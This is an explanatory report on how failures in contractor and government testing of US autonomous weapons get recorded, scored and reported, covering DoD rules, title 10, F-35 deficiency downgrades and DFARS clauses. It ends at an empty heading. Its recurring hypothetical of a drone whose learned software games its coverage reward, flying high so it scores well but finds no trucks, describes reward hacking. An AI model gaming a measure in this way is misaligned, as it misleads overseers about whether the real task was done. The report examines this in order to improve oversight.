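# Who Reports Failures When Contractors Test Autonomous Military Systems

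## Who tests American weapons, and where

The United States military buys most of its weapons from private companies, and a new weapon normally goes through years of testing before the military buys it in quantity. The company tests its own product first. Government engineers then check it against the specification, and later ordinary troops try it under conditions close to combat. Different people run these tests, often on different ground, and they keep separate records. The Defense Department sets most of the rules. (Many official documents since September 2025 call it the Department of War. As the trade news site MeriTalk explains, the new name is a secondary title that the department adopted after a presidential order.)

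### One drone, three kinds of test

An Army contractor might be building a small drone that searches an area for enemy vehicles without anyone steering it.

The first stage is contractor testing, in which a company tests its own product, usually at its own site or in its own simulator. The company's engineers run the drone's software through thousands of simulated searches, then fly real drones over a field near the plant. They write the test plan, decide which flights count and keep the logs on company servers. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation* (2020), its instruction on developmental testing, gives a government official called the chief developmental tester the job of overseeing this work and helping the Army judge the results, but that official may not be present when a drone crashes.

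Developmental testing checks whether the drone meets its specification. Suppose the Army wants it to fly for ninety minutes and detect a truck two kilometers away. A government test organization flies the drone at a government range, probably with company engineers on hand, and measures both. The data go into a repository, which the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires the Army's program manager to maintain. For programs under Pentagon test oversight, reports and supporting data also go to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's technical archive.

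The line between these two kinds of testing is blurry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counts company tests as part of developmental testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), while the department's 2024 instruction lists them separately. What happens to a test record depends less on the label than on who ran the test and whose computer holds the log.

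Then comes operational testing. Soldiers of the kind who would use the drone in war take it on realistic missions, against an opposing force that jams its radio and hides trucks under nets. The Army's operational test agency plans and runs the event at a range or training area and stores the data. It reports to the head of the Army, to the program manager and, for programs under oversight, to the Pentagon's operational test office. Company employees stay out of it, apart from any who would also operate or maintain the drone in combat. (Live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a weapon or shoot it at realistic targets, runs alongside.)

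The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction tells the operational test agencies, which run this last stage, to use company and developmental test data as much as they can, once a formal scoring process has found the data good enough. A flight over the company's field can therefore count toward the final evaluation of the drone. That will probably happen more often. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the operational test office (DOT&E) called for steps to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate," the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The office reasons, sensibly, that faults are cheaper to fix when found early, but the change would also give more weight to tests that the company ran itself.

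### Company sites, government ranges and simulators

On a government range, the government normally owns the radars and cameras that track the drone, so it has a record of the flight that is independent of the company. At a company site, the only record may come from the company's own instruments.

Under the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction, programs use government test facilities unless the program manager shows, with a cost-benefit analysis, that an exception is cost-effective and gets it approved through the test plan. A company can still test at its own facilities before it brings a system to a government range.

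Ownership of a test site can also be a poor guide to who controls the data. Section 4174 of title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the government, under a research or development contract, to build test facilities for the contractor or lend them to it. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed, for fiscal 2027, a central list of test sites that the military could use, including for-profit facilities. A company can control the data even when the government has put money into the site or its testers visit.

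A simulator contains its builder's assumptions about how sensors, weather and targets behave. If the company's engineers leave something out, the simulator can't test the drone against it. The department addresses this problem through accreditation, an official certification that a simulation's results are acceptable for a particular use. An operational test agency must accredit a simulator before its results can replace live data in an operational evaluation, unless the operational test office waives the step. Simulators that support other acquisition decisions also need accreditation. A company that uses a simulator only to train or debug its own software doesn't need anyone's approval.

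### The program office, the testers and the auditors

The program office is the government team that manages the drone's contract, cost and schedule. Its head, the program manager, sets up the joint test team and arranges funding for the tests. The program manager also answers to superiors for cost and schedule, so the official who hears of a failure early often has a lot to lose from it.

Each military service has an operational test agency that reports to the service's chief and is independent of the program office. The Army's is the Test and Evaluation Command, and the Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force.

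The operational test office works from the Pentagon, and the services run the tests. The office keeps an oversight list of programs whose test plans and results it reviews. For those programs, its staff approve the operational test plans, analyze the data separately from the test agency, and report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It has had fewer people to do this since the Secretary ordered staff cuts in May 2025. A program can get on the list because it is expensive, because Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical fighting capability. A cheap drone could qualify for either of the last two reasons, or it could be left off. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing.

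GAO gets involved later, if at all, and usually at Congress's request. Its auditors read documents, visit sites and interview officials, but they don't run or approve tests. GAO's review of weapon testing policy, prompted by a provision in a House committee report, ran from August 2023 to December 2025 and included program documents from eight weapons. An audit that long can reveal a pattern, but it is a slow way to learn about a particular drone's recent failure.

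### Sections 139 and 4171

Two sections of title 10, the part of federal law that covers the armed forces, provide the legal basis for the independent side of this arrangement. Congress created the post of director of the operational test office in 1983, according to the legislative notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Under the current section 139, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can take views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval, and can see "all records and data in the Department of Defense" that the director considers necessary for the job.

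Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, bars a major program from moving beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until the service has finished initial operational testing and the director has reported on it. The report covers whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The congressional defense committees receive the report in the same form as the Secretary.

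Most of the limits on companies stop at operational testing:

| Rule | Does it reach contractor or developmental testing? |
|---|---|
| Company employees take no part in conducting a major program's initial operational test, unless they would support the weapon in combat (4171) | No |
| A company that helped develop, produce or test a weapon has no say in the criteria for operational test data and evaluation (4171) | No |
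| Simulation or paper analysis alone does not count as the required operational test (4171) | No |
| The director approves a major program's operational test plan in writing (4171) | No |
| The director may send observers (139) | Only to tests that the Missile Defense Agency conducts |
| The director has access to records (139) | Yes, if the records are in the Defense Department |
| The director has access to simulation data (139) | Only if the military proposes to use the simulation in operational or live-fire testing |

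One provision of section 4171 bars the director from hiring advisers on a weapon from among people who took part in developing, producing or testing it, except by written waiver. This includes people who took part only in early testing. But the provision restricts only the director's hiring, and does not affect who may fly the drone over the company's field or grade the flight.

The access rule depends on the phrase "in the Department of Defense." The director can have the drone's crash log if the company has given it to the program office. But if the log is still on a company server, section 139 gives the director no plain right to demand it, and someone in government has to obtain it under the contract. A lawyer might argue that the phrase also covers records the department is entitled to collect, and the text doesn't settle the question. The separate rule on simulation data lacks the phrase,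 so it may well cover a company's files, though only for simulations the military wants to use.

Section 139 also forbids giving the director any responsibility for developmental testing beyond advice. Congress amended the section in December 2025 but did not change the rule on records. The amendment gave the director access to the services' approved test plans and required the director to align operational testing with the goals of the acquisition system.

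The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction goes somewhat further. It requires program managers to give the operational test office prompt access to all records and data after a test event, including proprietary information. For developmental tests, the under secretary has access to "all government-accessible data," which again excludes whatever the government can't get from the company. For smaller programs not on the oversight list, following the instruction is only a "best practice." These rules may change soon. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year.

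### Five ways to buy a weapon

How much of this machinery applies to the drone depends on how the Army buys it.

A major program goes through the full testing process, including the section 4171 gate before full production. Major programs are also slow. In June 2025, GAO reported that the average expected time to a first usable capability was about 12 years across 79 of them.

The middle tier of acquisition is a fast route for prototyping and fielding that skips many of the steps in a major program. Systems on this route are usually tested in an operational demonstration. If a drone will go directly to the troops afterward, the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction calls for testers to run the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. If the drone will move to another acquisition route first, the demonstration supports only a preliminary evaluation.

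Programs on the software pathway deliver a first version within a year of committing the money, then add new capabilities at least once a year. Much of the testing is automated and happens inside the development pipeline, the chain of tools that builds and checks each new version. Operational test agencies are supposed to monitor those tests, even for versions that nobody plans to field, but only "as resources allow."

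An other transaction agreement is a legal agreement, often for a prototype, that is exempt from most standard procurement rules. The Army could use one within the middle tier. Such an agreement may lack the standard clauses that would give the government test data.

Finally, the company may build the drone at its own expense and offer it for sale when it works. There is then no program office or chief developmental tester during development, and the company decides what to show a prospective buyer. Government testers might first see the drone as a finished product, after several thousand flights that they know about only from the company's marketing material.

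The military can also field a weapon before operational testing is complete, whichever route it took. In that case, section 3601 of title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the director access to operational records from the field, which start after the company's tests are over. The Secretary decides when and how the director gets that access.

### A passing score for the wrong thing

The imagined drone is an autonomous system, meaning it chooses its own actions without continuous human control. Suppose its software learned to search by trial and error in the company's simulator, where it earned points for the share of the search area that its camera captured. The engineers wanted it to find trucks. The software learned to fly the drone as high as the rules allowed, because a single frame from that height takes in the whole valley. The drone scores close to 100 percent but finds no trucks, because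 each truck is only two pixels wide in the image. This is specification gaming, behavior that satisfies the literal measure of success without achieving the intended result. In systems that learn from a numerical reward, as this one did, researchers also call it reward hacking. It requires no bad intent, and the engineers may not notice it themselves.

Most reports of test failures start with somebody seeing a failure, but in this case nothing crashed and the test was logged as a pass. If an engineer at the company does look at the footage and work out what the drone is doing, that finding will be in the company's files. Sections 139 and 4171 apply least at this stage of testing, so people outside the company might never learn of it.

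## How a test event is recorded and classified as a failure

Military contractors usually log test failures in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, which consists of forms, a database, and a routine for working through each failure until someone fixes it or agrees to leave it unfixed. The standard descriptions of this routine were developed for hardware, much of it electronic, and they suit a burnt-out motor controller better than an odd decision by software.

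### From a crash to a closed report

Suppose one of the search drone's motors cuts out over the company's field and the drone comes down in a hedge. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a handbook on designing reliable electronics, describes fourteen steps that begin with someone observing the failure and writing it up. The report gives the place, date and time, the model, part and serial numbers of whatever failed, the symptoms, the observer's name, and any conditions that might matter, such as heavy rain. The Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992), a guide for program managers, adds the results of the equipment's self-checks and the number of hours it had run.

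Next, someone has to confirm that the failure was real. According to the primer, engineers can do this by making it happen again or by finding physical evidence, such as leaked fluid or a damaged part. They then trace the failure to the smallest unit they can replace, which here might be the motor controller. They install a good controller to see whether the drone flies properly, and test the suspect one separately.

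If the event is classified as a failure, analysts look for the root cause, using X-rays or a microscope if necessary, and search old reports for similar failures. A team from several engineering disciplines then chooses a correction, and the company makes the change on the test drone and flies it again. If the correction works, the company puts it into every drone it delivers. Otherwise, the team looks for another correction.

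Under the primer, a company can close a report once it has identified a sound correction and planned how to introduce it. If nobody can find a correction, the quality engineer and the project engineer can still close the report with their managers' agreement, as long as the investigation was thorough. A repeat of the failure should reopen it. This is reasonable for a one-off glitch that nobody can reproduce, but it means that a report marked "closed" in a contractor's database may describe a failure that hasn't been fixed.

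### Who handles the report

Almost everyone who handles the report works for the company. In the usual arrangement described in the Department of Defense's handbook, test and inspection staff start the reports, and the reliability engineering department runs the reporting system. The company's project managers review recommendations, authorize corrections and give directions on whether testing continues. The quality assurance department often sends the reports to the government.

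A very expensive or complex program may also have a failure review board, made up mostly of senior managers who can set priorities and schedules and find money for a correction. The government usually reserves the right to appoint a representative, but only as an observer. Most programs have no board, according to the Reliability Analysis Center. AIAA's *Performance-Based Failure Review Board (FRB) Requirements* (2009), an aerospace industry standard, allows one person to do the board's work on small projects, so a small drone project could probably do without a board. The person doing that work might also be responsible for the schedule.

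Large programs also produce more failure reports than their managers can read. The primer suggests a monthly report on the ten most significant failures. A busy program manager may see little else, and an oddity that broke nothing is unlikely to be included.

None of this binds a company unless it is in the contract. The Defense Department's former reliability standard, MIL-STD-785B, listed failure reporting and failure review boards as tasks a contract could impose. The department canceled that standard during the acquisition reforms of the 1990s and cut its reliability test staff (Glenn, Dube and colleagues, *Reliability and Maintainability Engineering Guidebook*, 2022). In December 1995, a separate standard on failure reporting became a handbook, *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (Department of Defense, 1995), which offers only guidance. The department revalidated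 the handbook in July 2019, and it is still current.

In their guidebook for Navy and Marine Corps programs, Glenn and colleagues recommend that program managers use a failure reporting system. They also explain that federal law requires managers to put measurable reliability requirements and engineering activities into contracts. Managers of major programs must justify leaving these out.

A contract can also require the company to deliver its failure reports. The Department of Defense's *Failure Analysis and Corrective Action Report* (2006) is a template for such reports. It covers the symptoms, the type of failure and what happened to the failed part, plus supplemental information such as the company's internal assessments and correspondence about the failure. If a program office doesn't buy this report, its access to that information depends on the rest of the contract and on any legal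 duty the company has to share records.

### What counts as a failure

People can disagree about whether an event was a failure. For example, they may disagree about whether a drone has failed if it lands hard, breaks a propeller and is flying again three minutes later. They may also disagree about whether a problem counts as a failure of the drone if a soldier put the propeller on badly.

The failure definition and scoring criteria document sets out which test events count as failures and to whom they are charged. For a trailer that carries Patriot missiles, *MIL-S-62469(AT)* defines failure as being unable to perform specified operational functions while the crew is moving the trailer or setting it up. It separates chargeable failures that affect the mission from those that don't. Under other military specifications, a malfunction does not count if the crew can fix it within a set time,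 which is two minutes for one piece of tank-mounted equipment and five minutes for another item.

Applied to the drone, the main rulings look like this:

| Ruling | Example | Does it count against the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and chargeable to the system | A motor controller burns out in normal flight | Yes |
| Relevant but chargeable to the operator | A soldier ignores a clear warning and takes off with a nearly empty battery | No |
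| Not relevant | A technician drops the drone in the workshop | No |
| No test | The range loses power halfway through the trial, so the testers discard it | No, and the flight hours may not count either |

The Patriot trailer specification treats "chargeable" and "relevant" as synonyms, while the Reliability Analysis Center has engineers apply them as separate labels when they close a report.

Scorers often work through a list of questions. The list in *RAM-D Definitions*, part of a military specification, has ten steps. An event does not count as a failure if another failure caused it. It also doesn't count if it created no serious hazard, left performance at an acceptable level and would not have stopped the mission. If the scorers still have doubts after the last step, they refer the event to a scoring conference of the user, the developer and the tester. The user represents the troops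 who will operate the weapon, and the developer is normally the government program office.

Section 4171 bars the company from setting the criteria, but only for a major program's operational tests. In its own tests, the company can both write and apply the criteria unless the contract provides otherwise.

SARS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British guide, advises defining failure criteria fully before testing starts, because after the test everyone knows which interpretation would produce a pass. In a presentation hosted by NDIA, a defense industry association, a U.S. Army working group listed failure definitions and scoring criteria among five systemic causes of reliability problems in Army programs.

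### Ten failures or four

The usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures, which is the total operating time divided by the number of chargeable failures. Suppose the drone flies for 1,000 hours and something goes wrong ten times. If all ten count, the mean is

1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 hours.

The Army requires 200 hours, so the drone fails. But now the scoring conference goes through the ten events and rules that six are not chargeable. The mean becomes

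1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 hours,

and the drone passes comfortably. The drone itself hasn't changed.

Five exclusions would have been enough, since 1,000 ÷ 5 is exactly 200. Each exclusion also raises the mean by more than the one before. Removing the first failure raises it from 100 hours to 111, and removing the sixth raises it from 200 to 250. The result of a close test can easily depend on one disputed event.

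If the drone's true mean time between failures is 100 hours and it fails at a constant rate, the chance of four or fewer failures in 1,000 hours is only about 3 percent, so luck would rarely have produced the same improvement as the six exclusions. Even if the exclusions are fair, the 250-hour result is uncertain. Four failures in 1,000 hours justify 80 percent confidence only that the true mean is above about 149 hours, which is well short of the requirement.

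Rulings can also save a lot of test time. The Department of Defense's handbook gives the example of a reliability test for equipment that should run for about 2,900 hours between failures. Under that plan, equipment with three failures can pass after 12,189 hours of operation, while equipment with four needs 14,155. If the scorers strike out one of the four failures, the test can end almost 2,000 equipment-hours sooner, which presumably suits everyone who is paying for the test or waiting for it to finish.

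Whether the six exclusions were right depends on what happened. Perhaps the range's generator failed three times and ended three trials, two technicians skipped a step in a clear manual, and a propeller that broke in an earlier, counted failure also cracked the camera. Such events are very weak evidence of how often the drone would fail in the field, and counting them would be unfair to the company. The testers should probably also remove the hours from the three abandoned trials. If those came to 100 hours, the mean would be 900 ÷ 4, or 225 hours, which still meets the requirement.

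Suppose instead that six different soldiers plugged in the battery the wrong way around, and each time the conference ruled it operator error. One such mistake might be carelessness, but if six trained soldiers make it, the connector is badly designed and soldiers in combat will make it too. In service, the drone would come down about every 100 hours, even if the test report gave a longer interval.

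Credit for corrections raises a similar problem. Some specifications let a scoring conference drop a failure once its members agree that a modification would have prevented it. This makes sense if the company has flown the modified drone long enough to show that the failure no longer occurs. Otherwise, the score relies partly on a prediction that the modification will work.

A reasonable rule of thumb is to ask whether the same event would happen to ordinary troops in normal use. If it would, excluding it hides a fault. Program offices could also report both figures, 100 hours and 250, with a line on each excluded event, because an official who sees only "250 hours" has little reason to look for the other six reports. The information should exist, since the handbook recommends investigating every failure, however rare or trivial it seems.

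Autonomy makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a failure. Nobody steers the search drone, but a soldier marks out the search area and presses the start button. If the drone flies into a power line, the company can argue that the soldier should have drawn the area differently. The criteria need to specify in advance which decisions the software is responsible for making.

### Deficiency reports and the F-35

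The government also keeps its own records of faults. A deficiency report is a formal government record of a fault in a weapon, ranked by severity. Defense News' *Five F-35 issues have been downgraded, but they remain unsolved* (2020) gives the definition of the more serious class, Category 1, for the F-35 fighter. A fault belongs there if it could do any of the following:

- cause death, severe injury or severe illness
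- cause loss of the aircraft or damage to it or its equipment
- critically restrict readiness for combat
- keep the jet from performing well enough to accomplish its missions
- stop work on the production line
- block essential test points

Category 2 covers lesser faults, which FlightGlobal's *Deficiencies could delay F-35 full-rate production* describes as those that could impede or constrain a successful mission.

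The F-35 had 966 open deficiencies in January 2018, of which 111 were in Category 1, according to GAO figures reported by FlightGlobal. At least 25 of those would have remained unresolved when full-rate production was due to begin. The Defense Department replied that it would resolve all the critical ones before the production decision, according to GAO. The program office planned to resolve them even earlier, before initial operational testing, which it hoped to start that fall.

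By May, there were 102 open Category 1 deficiencies. DOT&E, the operational test office, reported that the program and its stakeholders reviewed the list between May and July and moved many deficiencies to Category 2. That left 13 in Category 1 for the start of operational testing, and the number later rose to 15.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained the minutes of one of the meetings. POGO reported in *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to Complete Development* that the Deficiency Review Board downgraded 19 Category 1 deficiencies on June 4, 2018. Ten of these had no plan for correction. POGO called the changes "paperwork fixes."

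The group also objected to who attended. The National Interest's *The F-35 Has 966 "Still-Unresolved Design Flaws"*, a reprint of POGO's article, reports that only three attendees were from the operational test team. Eleven were from the Integrated Test Force, and POGO's sources said these testers effectively worked for the program office.

The program office rejected the criticism. Its spokesman, Joe DellaVedova, called the process "established, disciplined and transparent" in *Watchdog Slams F-35 Program for Taking Shortcuts That Could Harm Troops* (2018). He said the board had judged the categories using data and advice from the people who fly the jet, and that those users had approved the results.

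He is right that the severity of a fault can change. Pilots may find a safe way around it, or experience may show that it is rarer than testers feared, and a board that never downgraded anything would be ignoring evidence. But two of the downgrades in the same article are hard to reconcile with the definition of Category 1, which, read literally, covers both faults. In one, a transponder did not automatically send an emergency signal when a pilot ejected, so hours might pass before anyone knew about the crash. In the other, the tailhook on the Air Force version could damage the aircraft if the pilot used it after a brake failure.

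Operational testing of the F-35 began in December 2018 with 15 Category 1 deficiencies open, according to FlightGlobal's *DOT&E delivers another scathing report on F-35*. Lockheed Martin, which builds the jet, responded that the problems in DOT&E's report were well understood and that each had a resolution or an agreed path to one.

In June 2019 Defense News published details of 13 Category 1 deficiencies. By April 2020 the program office had also downgraded five of these to Category 2 without fixing them.

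The fall from 102 to 13 is therefore weak evidence of how much safer or more capable the F-35 had become. Some of the downgrades may well have been right, but a reader who saw only the Category 1 totals would have thought that engineers had fixed far more faults than they had. Outsiders could at least dispute the downgrades, because each fault had a report that gave its category, and someone had kept minutes when the category changed.

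### When nothing seems to fail

If a drone games its score, the failure might never reach the scoring conference. The first of the fourteen steps in the Department of Defense's handbook is for someone to observe a failure, and both the later steps and the scoring conference depend on having an event to examine.

The drone that raised its coverage score by flying too high to make out a truck has no broken part, so there is no serial number to put on the form. Its self-checks are normal, and the company logs each flight as a success. According to the handbook, successful operation "yields little information on which to base improvements." That is reasonable for a motor controller, but when software has learned by trial and error, an unusually good score may be a reason to look more closely.

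If this drone flew for 1,000 hours with no recorded failures, it would appear more reliable than the drone with four chargeable failures, even though that drone might have been finding trucks the whole time. On the same assumptions as before, the testers could be 80 percent confident that the first drone's mean time between failures was above about 620 hours, compared with only 149 hours for the second's.

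Suppose an engineer does notice that the drone always climbs to its maximum height. The behavior is easy to confirm because it happens on every flight, but the scoring criteria may not count it as a failure. The Patriot trailer specification, for example, defines failure as an inability to perform specified functions. Under that definition, if the drone's specified function is to photograph the search area and it does so, a scorer could follow the rules correctly and record no failure.

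The F-35 program's definition of Category 1 is more helpful here, since a drone that can't find trucks is not accomplishing its mission. But someone in government would have to learn of the problem before filing a deficiency report.

NASA's *GSFC-HDBK-8700*, a handbook on failure and anomaly review boards, uses a broader trigger, an "undesired or unexpected event." An engineer could use it to open a record because the flight path looked strange, without first proving that anything had failed. But the engineer would still have to look at the flight path, and might see no reason to when the coverage score is close to 100 percent.

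## What contractors must tell the government, and what happens if they do not

No general law requires a weapons company to tell the government that a test went badly. The duty to report comes mostly from contract clauses, each covering a particular problem, such as a dangerous part or a wrecked aircraft. If an engineer discovers that a search drone has been photographing a valley instead of finding trucks, the company has to tell the government only if one of these clauses covers the problem.

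The clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers the whole government, and its defense supplement, DFARS. Officials are rewriting both. Since February 1, 2026, defense contracting officers have used replacement texts, called class deviations, for many parts of the two rulebooks. In *PTM 26 001*, the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees work at company plants, told its staff to do the same. The council in charge of the FAR published proposed permanent rules in June and September 2026 and planned a last batch before the end of the year, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The clause numbers below are those in use in December 2026. Older contracts generally keep the clauses they began with.

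### Test reports and the data behind them

The government can learn about a company's tests most directly by buying the reports. A contract data requirements list sets out each document the company must deliver, when it is due and who receives it. The Defense Department's current data rules, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, limit the department to buying the data it needs. They also require contracts to specify those data and, where practicable, price each item separately. Test reports therefore have a visible cost, and a program manager who is short of money can save some by leaving them off the list.

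Clause 252.227-7996 lets the government withhold payment if a report on the list is late or inadequate. But the company only has to deliver what the list describes. If the list calls for the coverage score from each flight, the drone company meets its obligation by truthfully reporting 99 percent.

Data rights are the government's legal permission to obtain, use and share a company's technical data and software. Permission to use a file and delivery of the file are separate matters, and the government can have unlimited rights in a test log that it has never seen. Under the main data rights clause, 252.227-7989, it gets unlimited rights in test data if the contract specified the test as part of the work. For most other technical data, its rights depend on who paid for the development:

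| Who paid | What the government may do with the data |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Anything, including publication |
| The government and the company | Use the data freely inside government and share them outside for government purposes, normally for five years, after which the rights become unlimited |
| The company alone | Use the data inside government, with a few exceptions for outsiders |

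Suppose the Army's contract specifies twenty test flights and a summary report. The company flies them, writes the report and keeps the full flight logs. On its own initiative, it also runs 40,000 simulated searches and saves a trace of each one, a step-by-step record of what the software detected and did. An analyst would be most likely to see the drone learning to climb by reading these traces. The Army has unlimited rights in the flight logs and may have narrower rights in the traces. But it ordered only the summary, so the company doesn't have to send the logs or the traces.

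The government can sometimes order such files later. Clause 252.227-7995, on deferred ordering, covers data and software that the company generated under the contract. The government can place an order until three years after it accepts the last item or the contract is terminated, whichever is later. The version in force until this year, DFARS's *Deferred Ordering of Technical Data or Computer Software* (1988), let the company charge for converting, copying and delivering the files.

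This is a useful power, but the clause has to be in the contract. It also applies only to data that the company first created in performing that contract, which leaves out anything from an earlier project or from the company's own research. And somebody in government has to suspect that the traces exist and are worth paying for. (Access to the data that trained the drone's software raises further problems, which the Pentagon's AI testing rules address.)

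Even after a company delivers data, officials normally can't show them to an outside expert without the company's permission if the company paid for the development and the data carry limited rights. Support contractors who help the government oversee a program are an exception, provided they are independent of the company and its competitors. So analysts hired by the operational test office could probably see limited-rights data, but a university researcher or a reporter could not.

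### Seventy-two hours for a safety problem

The strictest deadline is in DFARS clause 252.246-7003, *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023). A company has 72 hours after discovering a safety problem, or getting credible information about one, to notify both the contracting officer who awarded the contract and the one who administers it. A written account must follow within five working days, with a summary of the defect, a chronology and a list of the items it may affect.

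Two kinds of problem trigger the notice. One is any departure from requirements in a critical safety item, meaning a part whose failure could have a "safety impact." The other is any nonconformance or deficiency in a weapon or its components that *may* have such an impact. The clause defines a safety impact as any of the following:

- death, permanent disability, or an injury or illness that requires hospitalization
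- loss of a weapon system
- property damage of more than $1 million

This fairly broad duty applies before anyone gets hurt and extends to many subcontractors. A notice does not count as an admission of responsibility, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to delay it. The clause survived the rewrite with its number unchanged. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* requires contracting officers to put it in contracts for weapon systems and their main components, including purchases of commercial products.

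If the drone's battery catches fire in a way that could kill a technician, the company clearly has to report it. The high-flying drone is a harder case. A government lawyer might argue that the fault "may result in a safety impact" because a soldier could die if the drone misses an enemy vehicle. The company's lawyer would reply that the clause is about equipment that injures people or destroys property, and that a drone that meets its specification has no deficiency. The clause doesn't define "deficiency." The company also makes the initial judgment itself, within three days, perhaps while a delivery is due.

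The clause covers systems that the government has acquired, or that the company services for the government, under the contract. A company could argue that a prototype it still owns isn't covered yet. The notice goes to contracting officers, so the operational testers hear about it only if someone passes it on.

### Reporting bad parts to everyone who might use them

The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program is a shared database that agencies and companies use to learn about faulty and counterfeit parts. If one supplier's motor controllers burn out, a company using the same controllers in a different drone needs to know. DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Reporting of Nonconforming Items to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program*, a 2019 final rule, made reporting to the database a contract duty.

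Under FAR 52.246-26, a company has 60 days to report a counterfeit or suspected counterfeit item, or a serious nonconformance in a common item, meaning one with more than one application. It must also notify the contracting officer of counterfeit or suspected counterfeit items. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 46 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) reproduces the government-wide replacement text, which contains the current instructions on when to use the clause. For defense contracts, these instructions cover items under higher-level quality standards, some critical items, and most larger purchases of electronics. They exclude products bought under the commercial purchasing rules.

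A nonconformance is a departure from what the contract requires, so the drone that can't find trucks may not have one. If the contract calls for 95 percent coverage and the drone delivers 99, it conforms, even if its pictures are useless. The definition of a "major" nonconformance includes one that would probably make a product much less usable for its "intended purpose," but the product must still depart from the contract. Search software written for a single drone also probably isn't a common item. The database works best for parts like bolts and chips, which many companies buy and which clearly meet or fail their specification.

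When the government buys a commercial product, it must also normally rely on the company's own quality system instead of inspecting and testing the product before the company offers it for acceptance. A company that developed the drone at its own expense and sold it as a commercial product would benefit from both this rule and the commercial exclusion.

If the government finds that a product does not meet the contract's requirements, it can reject the product, demand a correction or accept it at a lower price. Its position is weaker after acceptance. Under the Defense Department's rules, when the warranty has expired and no other contractual remedy remains, the contracting officer must "request" that the company fix the problem for free.

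### When an aircraft crashes

A crash is much harder to overlook than a bad search pattern and is subject to more rules. Two clauses in DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 28* cover aircraft in a company's possession.

The ground and flight risk clause, 252.228-7001, is mainly about who pays. The government insures the aircraft itself, and the company bears a share of any loss. That share is the smallest of $200,000, 20 percent of the aircraft's price and 20 percent of the contract's price. If a $300,000 drone crashes under a $5 million contract, the company pays

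0.20 × $300,000 = $60,000,

and it can't charge that to the government as a cost. It must also give the contracting officer a statement of which aircraft was damaged and the time and origin of the damage. The clause sets no deadline for the statement.

The government bears the risk in flight only if one of its representatives has approved in writing, beforehand, the flight and the crew, which includes a drone's operator. This requirement may be the clause's most useful feature for a tester, because it leaves a government record that the flight was planned, whatever the company later reports.

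But the clause doesn't apply to contracts under the commercial purchasing rules. It also doesn't apply to contracts for drones in the two lightest military classes, roughly those under 55 pounds, if the price is below the department's threshold for a Class C mishap. The department set that threshold at $60,000 in 2019. An aircraft that the company owns and doesn't plan to deliver is covered only if the contracting officer decides that covering it is in the government's interest.

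The company writes the first account of the cause, and the clause also gives it a financial interest in what that account says. The government doesn't cover damage from "workmanship errors," meaning tasks someone performed incorrectly, so the company would have to pay for all of it. Damage caused by a propeller that a technician left loose would cost the company far more than damage caused by a gust of wind.

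The mishap reporting clause, 252.228-7005, is in some ways stronger. The company must "promptly" give the administrative contracting officer all pertinent facts about each mishap involving an aircraft, missile or space launch vehicle that it is building, modifying or repairing under the contract, and must cooperate with any government investigation. The instructions for using the clause have no exception for small or cheap drones. But the clause doesn't define a mishap, and it doesn't cover boats or ground vehicles. A company that wrecks an autonomous boat in testing therefore doesn't have to report it under this clause, although its contract may include a special reporting requirement.

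The Defense Department also has its own system for investigating mishaps, under Instruction 6055.07, which classifies them by injury and cost. The system covers harm to the department's people and property, and harm that its operations cause to others. Coverage therefore depends heavily on who owns the damaged property. The Army can investigate if a company crashes a drone the Army lent it, because Army property has been damaged. But if the company crashes its own prototype on its own land and damages only its own property, the system generally doesn't apply unless the contract extends it.

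Crash reports may go to other agencies instead of the program office. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires operators of small civil drones to notify it within ten days of a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

### Why safety findings are privileged

A serious military crash often leads to two investigations. The safety investigation is meant only to prevent future crashes. A separate legal or accident investigation gathers evidence for claims, discipline and the public.

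Safety investigators can promise witnesses, including a company's employees, that their statements will stay confidential. The military treats those statements as privileged, along with the investigators' deliberations and their conclusions about the cause. It doesn't release any of this to the public or use it to punish people or settle who owes what under a contract.

The Supreme Court upheld part of this arrangement in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). An Air Force pilot was badly hurt ejecting from his plane and sued the companies that made the ejection equipment. The companies used the Freedom of Information Act to request the confidential statements, but the Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold them.

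A good argument for the privilege is that an engineer who knows the simulator left out crosswinds is more likely to admit it on the first day if the admission can't be used in a lawsuit. The rest of the fleet may be flying with the same fault, so a frank answer now could be more useful than a public one in two years. Facts such as flight data and photographs of the wreckage don't become privileged merely because a safety board has used them.

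Because of the privilege, outsiders may not see the best explanation of why an autonomous system behaved as it did. They can often work out from photographs why a wing broke, but explaining why software took a strange path may depend on engineers' accounts of how they trained it, which the privilege protects. Legal investigators can interview the same people again without the promise, but those people may then be more careful about what they say. Smaller mishaps often get no legal investigation. In civil aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings on the causes of accidents.

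### Agreements without the standard clauses

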